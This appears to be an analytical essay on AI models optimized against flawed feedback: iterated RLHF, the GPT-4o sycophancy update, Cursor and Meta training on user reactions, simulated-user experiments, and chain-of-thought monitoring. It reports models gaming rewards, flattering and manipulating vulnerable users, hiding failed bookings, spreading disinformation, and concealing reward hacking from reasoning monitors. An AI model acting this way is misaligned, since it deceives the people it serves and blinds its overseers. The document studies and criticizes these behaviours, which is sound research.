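*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small model. Heavy optimization in the first round made the model worse than it had been at the start, but after four rounds it stayed better than at the start. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. Keeping all the old labels and restarting from the original model each round worked best. Models that continued from an overoptimized version struggled to recover. A developer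 using the best method would have to pay for new labels in every round and discard some of the previous training.

Other methods reduce the decline in quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. Leaving out half raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but raised its peak score only from 67.5% to 69.8%. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's faults in place, and proposes repairing them before training.

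### Who can see the peak

A developer that can measure true quality can test the model at intervals and keep the best version, so it does not need to prevent the fall in quality. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for grading every answer but affordable for a check every 20 steps. If each check covered as many answers as one training step, it would cost about as much as 20 steps of ordinary grading, doubling the total grading bill.

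For open-ended work, people may need to do the check. Suppose bankers compare 100 of the merger model's analyses with the starting model's every 20 steps of a 600-step run. At $150 per comparison, the 30 checks would cost $450,000. Each would measure the model's win rate to within about ten percentage points. That could miss a small decline, but quality changes slowly near its peak, so stopping slightly late would lose little of it.

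Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure: how much the model's answers changed when it could see the rubric. Once training had taught the model to meet the rubric unprompted, seeing the rubric changed little. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. With the strong judge, however, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. Developers can use this sign to detect a weak judge, but not to detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

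A developer that tests its finished model with the same judge used to train it sees only a rising score, so it has every reason to keep training after quality has peaked. More computing power lets it go further past that point. A rival with an independent test can stop earlier, but this will win clients only if they can tell good advice from advice that is merely long.

Competition therefore gives a developer a reason to use a flawed signal, but no reason to keep optimizing it after quality starts to fall if the developer has a better measure of quality. This weakens the pressure argument where such a measure exists. Stopping at the peak does less to protect coarse oversight, because only average quality is highest there. In the earlier example of training with a penalty, undetectable omissions rose from one analysis in 10,000 to about 1.5%. If each omission made an analysis ten points worse,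 the average would fall by only about 0.15 points, and an improvement of 0.2 points in the other analyses would outweigh it. The developer could stop at the peak and still release a model that hides debts far more often than the original.

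## Training on business metrics and the worry about easy-to-measure goals

A company with a product in use often has no better measure of quality than clicks, ratings and renewals. These arrive quickly and in large numbers, and the company can train on them or use them to decide which model to release. Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that a society relying on such measures could gradually lose control of its own direction.

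### What trial and error can reach

In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or model Bob's behavior and search for actions that would win his vote. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome.

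A board votes on a proposed merger within weeks, so a model that advises on mergers could quickly learn which wording gets deals approved, but not which deals were worth approving.

Christiano gives several more such pairs, including reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and improving people's reported satisfaction versus helping them live well. Institutions already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens this gap in difficulty because it can test an enormous number of strategies, but only against results that someone can measure.

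The proxies work at first, when companies serve customers to earn profits and police forces respond to complaints. Christiano expects that with enough optimization, profits will come mostly from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and complaints will fall because the police suppress them.

People would notice the early failures, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. Christiano thinks these repairs would work for a while. But as the system grew more complex, people would no longer be able to work out by reasoning which repairs would help, so they would have to choose those by trial and error too, using some other easily measured result. Suppose a developer finds that its merger model flatters chief executives, adds a penalty for flattery and watches whether complaints fall. Complaints would fall if the model became honest, but also if its flattery became harder to notice.

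Eventually, millions of AI systems would also resist large reforms, because the reforms would obstruct the simple goals those systems were pursuing. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while.

### Objections and replies

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Ngo (2021) doubted that competition would push companies this far. The biggest technology companies have enough cash to pass up some gains, governments already regulate finance and healthcare against much smaller dangers, and growth comes mainly from innovation, which is hard to measure. Optimizing a proxy can also do a lot of good. Google tunes its search engine mainly for measurable results, and it has still made information far easier to find. Ngo did expect races to the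 bottom in some areas, such as addictive news feeds.

Ngo also argued that companies which chase short-term numbers tend to lose. One that maximizes short-term customer retention, for example, loses customers in the long term. In the discussion of the post, Christiano replied that long-term growth is easy to measure too, and that successful companies use short-term figures as steps toward it. For merger advice, ten years of renewals would be a better guide than this quarter's ratings, but a client who never discovers that the advice was bad will renew anyway.

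In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to this worry using the theory of employers and agents. He points out that agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, when their employers cannot see everything they know and do. Economists usually model these agents as perfectly rational and still find that the rents are modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with smarter ones.

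In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson put this objection to Christiano, who said his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In his scenario, the main loss comes later, when AI systems have accumulated enough wealth and influence to shape the future and humans hold a smaller share of both. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent, so the theory is little help in understanding what happens when people employ AI systems smarter than themselves. Hanson's point still matters for ordinary products, because a model trained on business metrics can manipulate its users a little and still leave them better off overall.

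Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how developers would use feedback. Developers need so much feedback for training that each judgment has to be cheap. They can spend far more per judgment when deciding whether to release or withdraw a model, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times more by one commenter's estimate. Ngo expected this more expensive feedback to expose models that had learned to exploit the cheap kind, because the models would never have trained on the expensive kind.

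Christiano thought the two kinds would be more alike. He expected developers to design their training to produce models that pass the release tests, trying several methods and keeping whichever worked. He also thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans, which would allow even slow results to be used as training data. He later conceded that his original story was probably unrealistic in several ways.

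### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when the training feedback and the release test are alike. In April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI writes that it is "always experimenting with new signals, but each one has its quirks". The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

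Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores one point less than a candid one on the primary signal. One change to training adds 0.6 points for flattery, and another adds 0.5. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1 points.

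If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β = 0.2, the first change alone would make flattering answers about seven times rarer relative to candid ones, and the second alone would make them about twelve times rarer. Making both changes would make them about 1.6 times more common, which a developer would not discover by testing each change separately.

OpenAI then tested the combined update, and the results of its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

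The company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and decided to release the update. The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

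OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good.

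The account is strong evidence that a leading developer will train on a signal it knows to be imperfect. It is weaker evidence of how much harm that signal did, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings.

The A/B test could not have provided the independent check that Ngo hoped for. It measured thumbs ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers raised doubts independently of this feedback, and they had no authority to stop the release.

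OpenAI reversed the mistake within days, as one would expect on the market view. But the sycophancy was easy to notice, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. A milder version might have stayed in use. OpenAI also promised to measure long-term satisfaction, which is the kind of repair Christiano described, replacing one proxy with a better one, though flattery can raise long-term satisfaction too.

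The episode also shows what coarse oversight can miss. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. A reviewer who read one overly supportive reply might reasonably have approved it, because much of the problem was how often the model replied that way.

### Edits, clicks and hearts

Other companies have described training on live use in more detail. Cursor makes two products that learn from programmers' behavior. Tab suggests the next change to a program as the programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

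0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the length of the suggestion. Cursor works in rounds of about two hours, each time releasing a new version and collecting responses to it for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers gained mainly by having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. A cruder reward for every acceptance would not have measured that improvement.

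Cursor's other product, Composer, is an agent that edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came back 10.3% faster.

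Composer found at least two ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave a tool an invalid command, so the model learned to give invalid commands deliberately to avoid a penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

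Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The two examples support this argument, which applies the market view inside a single company. But both tricks made the product visibly less useful, and users typically responded within an hour. If Composer wrote code with a hidden security hole, the user might keep the edit and send no complaint, and the training would count it as a success. Cursor does not rely on user reactions alone, since it also runs each new version through separate tests before release.

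Meta's advertising model is a purer case of persuasion. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), the metric is the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image and audience. The researchers paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used the reward model to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites advertisers' text.

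For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a likely range of about 0.7% to 13% based on the standard error. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

Meta had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they use clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal. An ad that makes people curious could attract many clicks and few sales. Advertisers can detect this by counting sales, and they have reason to because they pay for the ads. Nobody measures whether the people who clicked were glad they did. These readers are in Bob's position, and the training rewards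 only persuasion.

The researchers suggest using the same method for customer-support agents, with the share of problems resolved as one possible metric. If a company counts a request as resolved when the customer stops writing, an agent could raise its score with slow, unhelpful answers that make people give up. A company that paid its AI supplier for each resolved request would give the supplier a similar incentive, unless the company also checked whether customers came back with the same problem.

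*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by another team at Meta, describes training a general chatbot using the heart emojis that people can attach to Meta AI's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted, slightly better than thumbs-ups did, whether people would still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

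The chatbot received 9.7% more hearts in live tests when training gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A weight of 0.3 led to 28% more, or roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts, which people often give at the end of a conversation.

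Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the models kept their helpfulness and safety, but their results show that both scores fell when they added the new reward. Giving that reward a larger weight caused a larger drop in helpfulness. They also found that the heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them. The flawed signal here worked against the safety signal, and the developer had to balance the two.

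### Choosing models and replies by the numbers

A company can also use a metric to choose among a model's replies without training that model on it. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labeled past replies by how users reacted. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Other labels came from star ratings and requests for a different reply. The company trained a separate reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

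The chatbot's own weights did not change, yet conversations became up to 70% longer and the number of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. People may have talked longer because they enjoyed it more or because they found it harder to stop, and conversation length doesn't show which. Chai planned to train the chatbot itself next, using the latest conversations.

Even without training, choosing among replies puts pressure on a chatbot's output that adds up over a conversation. Picking the best of four replies moves the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of about log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64. Over a conversation with 50 replies, the total can reach 32. The system can choose only from replies the original chatbot might have written, so it can't produce a habit such as "Sending Love!" unless the chatbot already writes that occasionally.

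Choosing among finished models by a metric usually applies much less pressure than training on it. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares the average time each visiting user spends with a chatbot across groups given different models. A company that used such a test to pick the best of ten models would be choosing among ten sets of habits. By comparison, Meta's training for hearts ran for around 10,000 steps with 128 prompts each, and the model wrote four responses to every prompt, so the reward models could influence the choice among about five million responses.

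The difference between training on a metric and using it to choose changes shrinks when a company makes many small choices. Suppose a developer considers 20 changes to its training and keeps each one that raises user ratings. If the effects add up, these 20 yes-or-no decisions select the highest-rated of about a million possible models. The developer never trained the model on the ratings, but they can still shape much of its character. Christiano made a related point about A/B testing. He thought it would steer the future toward whatever it selected for if companies applied it on a large enough scale for long enough.

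A metric used for selection can also block improvements. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in actual hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They proposed using the score to stop releases that users would like less. But a new version that correctly refused more harmful requests might score lower and be stopped. They recommend combining the score with separate checks of safety and accuracy, and warn that on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone. The correlation was measured on models that had not been trained for hearts, and it may be weaker in models that have.

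Ngo took some comfort from the slowness of long-term trial and error. Ngo thought most human progress comes from deliberate design and from experiments that take days or weeks, so selection on results that take a year would have little influence. This makes models less likely to learn to game slow measures, but it also means that fast measures get most of the optimization. A company that releases a new version every five hours could adjust its model about 1,750 times a year based on whether users keep an edit.

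## Experiments on training for user approval and market success

Academic researchers have run more controlled experiments than the GPT-4o update, using smaller models and comparing each one before and after training for approval or sales. In most of these experiments, AI models simulated the users. This let the researchers reward harmful advice without hurting anyone, but it also meant that the researchers decided what the users would reward.

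### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn good ratings in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
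| Advice | A user hesitates over a risky step, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users take the step |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations while another AI model played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and began the next round with the updated chatbot. KTO can learn from a rating of one answer without a second answer to compare it with, so it works with the single ratings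 that companies get from real users.

The chatbot behaved well in almost all cases at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to do it without anyone noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

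Williams and colleagues built much of the reward for harm into their instructions. They told the AI playing a therapy user that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the bad decision. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and they told the chatbot in its instructions that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one. In the advice setting, users who took the risky step went on to enjoy it. The researchers accept that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many real users reward harmful advice, but it shows that where some do, ordinary safety training may not stop a model from learning to give it.

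### One user in fifty

Most people who ask a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Vulnerable users rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, and the others rated it highly for telling them to stop. The chatbot also received notes about each user's history and character, like the memory feature in a commercial product. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

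A small share offers little protection because the chatbot can treat the two groups differently. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by five. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, and a share s of them are vulnerable, encouragement raises the average rating only when

3s > 5(1 − s),

which requires s to be above 62.5%. If the chatbot can tell them apart, encouraging the vulnerable ones raises the average whatever their share. Having fewer of them only gives training fewer examples to learn from.

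The chatbot could use almost any clue to identify vulnerable users. In one version of the experiment, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the first group faster than it had from descriptions of gullible users. In another, half the users were vulnerable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to guess who was vulnerable from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

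A merger model trained on client ratings could similarly learn which chief executives want support for a deal they have already chosen. Learning such individual preferences would be harder with bankers who grade its work for a data company, because the model normally has no information about the banker who will read an analysis. Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction between users and paid annotators, though a model can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

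Targeted harm is also hard to detect with standard tests. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user rewarded harm. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded it, the scores did not change.

Reading real conversations would work better if the reviewer knew to check the therapy ones. A random sample of 300 therapy conversations would almost certainly include some vulnerable users. But if therapy made up only 1% of the chatbot's traffic, a random sample of 300 from all its conversations would have about a 94% chance of including no vulnerable therapy users.

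Within the simulation, these results are good evidence for the pressure argument's premise about the shared network. Training on the flawed signal produced egregious failures in a model that had rarely shown them, mostly in cases that general tests don't cover.

### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training, where they made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the remedy worked.

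They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations from the training data. One version of the filter gave a yes or no, another applied a long list of principles, and a third used a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a claim users would have discovered was false anyway. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by suggesting other dates or destinations. The filter often missed this, although its input included the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

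In the therapy and politics experiments, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. This happened because, among the remaining replies, those that went furthest toward what users wanted still got the highest ratings.

Defenders of separation expect this problem when a developer uses a safety check in training. The results also give some support to their alternative, which is to keep the check out of training. GPT-4o-mini could recognize overt harm in the therapy and politics settings, so a developer could have used it to block harmful replies there before users saw them. It would have been much less useful against a chatbot that gently discouraged people from booking a flight.

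Monitoring a model's reasoning might catch more. The researchers asked a trained chatbot to reason privately before answering a user who wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. In its reasoning, the chatbot wrote that she was easily influenced and added, "I'll use this to my advantage". But it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get it to state its motives.

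### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write messages that would be chosen over a competing message, rather than messages that would be rated highly. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

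For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each one compared the two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one message.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that produced it, and trained the model to imitate both. They discarded the losing message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience had thought:

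total loss = loss on the winning message + λ × loss on the audience's thoughts.

They set λ, the weight on the second part, to 1. The thoughts contain information that a vote leaves out. A customer might choose a pitch because it mentions battery life but dislike its pushy tone, and text feedback lets the model learn about both.

El and Zou report in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so a 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of the comparisons. The increases in harm are instead relative to the untrained model's rate of the same harm, which was low.

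| | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after training | 56.3% | 54.9% | 57.5% |
| Model and method | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback |
| Headline rise in harm | 14.0% | 22.3% | 188.6% |
| Model and method | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback |
| Harmful share of messages, before and after | 2.28% → 2.60% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
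| Rise in harm for the model with the headline win rate | 5.7% | 26.2% | 188.6% |

Only in the social media pair do the gain and the harm come from the same trained model. In the other two pairs, they come from different models, though harm also rose in the models that produced the gains.

The counts behind the percentages are small. Each model wrote messages for 1,024 items, so deceptive pitches rose from about 23 to 27, election messages with disinformation from 58 to 71, and social media posts with disinformation from 17 to 49. If each message is treated as an independent trial, chance could easily explain the first two increases but not the third.

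Another AI model, GPT-4o, decided which messages were harmful. It counted any number not in the source as disinformation. One post, for example, gave a death toll of 80 where the article had reported at least 78. This rule would miss false claims without numbers and flag correct figures taken from elsewhere. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for most kinds of harm. But each set included only ten harmless messages, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which could matter when so few messages are harmful.

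El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Every trained model again beat its untrained version, but harm rose in 13 of 20 measurements, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric increased in every case. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Even with the first audience, Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell by 15% to 29%.

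Most of the models' gains also did not depend on the messages flagged as deceptive. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. Even if all of these had won their comparisons, they would have added at most 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, disinformation could have added at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points. The rest must have come from livelier writing or from exaggeration that the check did not cover. A developer with a good enough check could therefore have blocked the flagged messages and kept most of the gain, which supports the defenders of separation.

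### Choices by real people

El and Zou also tested the sales result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from Llama before training and one from the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. El and Zou's statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

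This result supports the premises that customers notice small differences and that a developer who refuses to train on a quality signal gives up a gain. However, the participants were not spending money, and the test did not measure whether they also preferred deceptive descriptions.

Neither experiment tests what rivals would do. El and Zou's trained models competed against their own untrained versions, with no prices, reviews or returned goods. A seller with an honest pitch could not win by exposing a rival's false one, and the audience could not check a claim or remember being misled. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge and punish fabrication. The simulated users in the therapy experiment likewise rated a single reply, before it had any consequences.

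Studies with real people have found milder versions of the same problems. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that training a model to earn heart emojis from users increased them most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be most open to emotional influence. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate answers.

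The harm in Meta's test depended on the weight given to the hearts. The smaller weight lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score by 4%, and the larger one lowered it by 16%. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger, and only the larger produced repeated goodbyes in one conversation. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. A developer could therefore use a small weight to get a modest gain from the flawed signal with modest harm, as the overoptimization curves would suggest.

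### Ratings after the outcome

Changing when users give ratings can reduce the harm much further. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on simulated ratings given either right after the conversation or after the shopper learned how the purchase turned out. They also tested restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

In the shopping test, only the chatbot could see the full details of three products. Liang and colleagues scored the result for the shopper as

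- 0 for buying nothing,
- −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

A shopper who paid $800 when a suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75.

When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout, while the shopper's actual result fell below zero, meaning that buying nothing would have been better. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the televisions did. The premise that training on an unreliable signal improves the product was false here, although a developer watching the ratings would have seen steady improvement.

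When ratings were delayed, shoppers were more satisfied and got better results. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses an AI model to simulate what happens after the purchase. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by raising the shopper's expectations. If it falsely promises 8K resolution, the rater learns that the television lacks it. Liang and colleagues also report that the method improved results and satisfaction in a study with human users.

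Although the chatbots were trained only on shopping, the effects carried over to other tasks. Those trained with delayed ratings did better on general tests of truthfulness and made-up facts than those trained with immediate ratings. On one truthfulness test, the model trained with immediate ratings did worse than it had before training. This again supports the premise about the shared network, and it also means that fixing one training signal can improve behavior on other tasks.

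Customers who remember bad purchases would give a developer a commercial reason to use delayed ratings, as the market view predicts. The developer would still have to attract those customers first, perhaps against a rival whose chatbot makes better promises. The method also needs outcomes that someone can simulate reliably. A developer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. Rating merger advice this way would require a simulation that could predict whether two companies will do better together, and a client with such a simulation would have little need for the advice.

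## Whether developers can leave a useful signal out of training

Meta and OpenAI trained chatbots on hearts and thumbs-up ratings despite knowing these signals were flawed. OpenAI and Google have been more cautious about a model's written reasoning, which developers can read for signs of misconduct. Both companies have argued against rewarding or penalizing the content of this reasoning in training. Written reasoning is therefore the clearest test of whether developers can leave a useful signal out of training.

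### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Developers have models write out a chain of thought to get better answers to hard problems. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, points out that this has an accidental safety benefit, because people and weaker, more trusted models can read the thoughts.

Suppose a model writes a merger analysis that leaves out the target's pension debts. The analysis looks the same whether the model overlooked the debts or left them out to please the client, but the model's reasoning may reveal which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

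In 2025, OpenAI reported that an AI monitor caught far more reward hacking in programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. When the company penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to hack, the model learned to stop revealing the intention but often kept hacking. OpenAI advised other developers against this kind of training. That advice came up in *Scaling "Thinking"*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead for Google's Gemini 2.5.

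Like other penalties for detected failures, penalizing misconduct that a model mentions in its reasoning favors misconduct that raises the quality score and goes unmentioned. The reasoning then becomes less useful as evidence, because its contents affect the reward.

Later in 2025, Korbak and researchers from several competing companies and outside institutions published an appeal to preserve readable reasoning, which they called a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train.

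### Google's accidental penalty

Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, illustrate the reason with a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

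Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the totals would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
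| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, but a developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. The reasoning was still of some use, since it mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, because hacking can also increase when a model trains on any flawed reward.

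The accident shows that leaving a signal out of training also takes careful engineering. A developer may use hundreds of graders, and the policy fails if even one of them receives the model's full output instead of just the final answer. With 200 graders and an independent 1% chance of this mistake in each, the chance of at least one mistake is 87%. Removing the reasoning at a single point, before any grader receives the output, would be safer than relying on every team to remove it.

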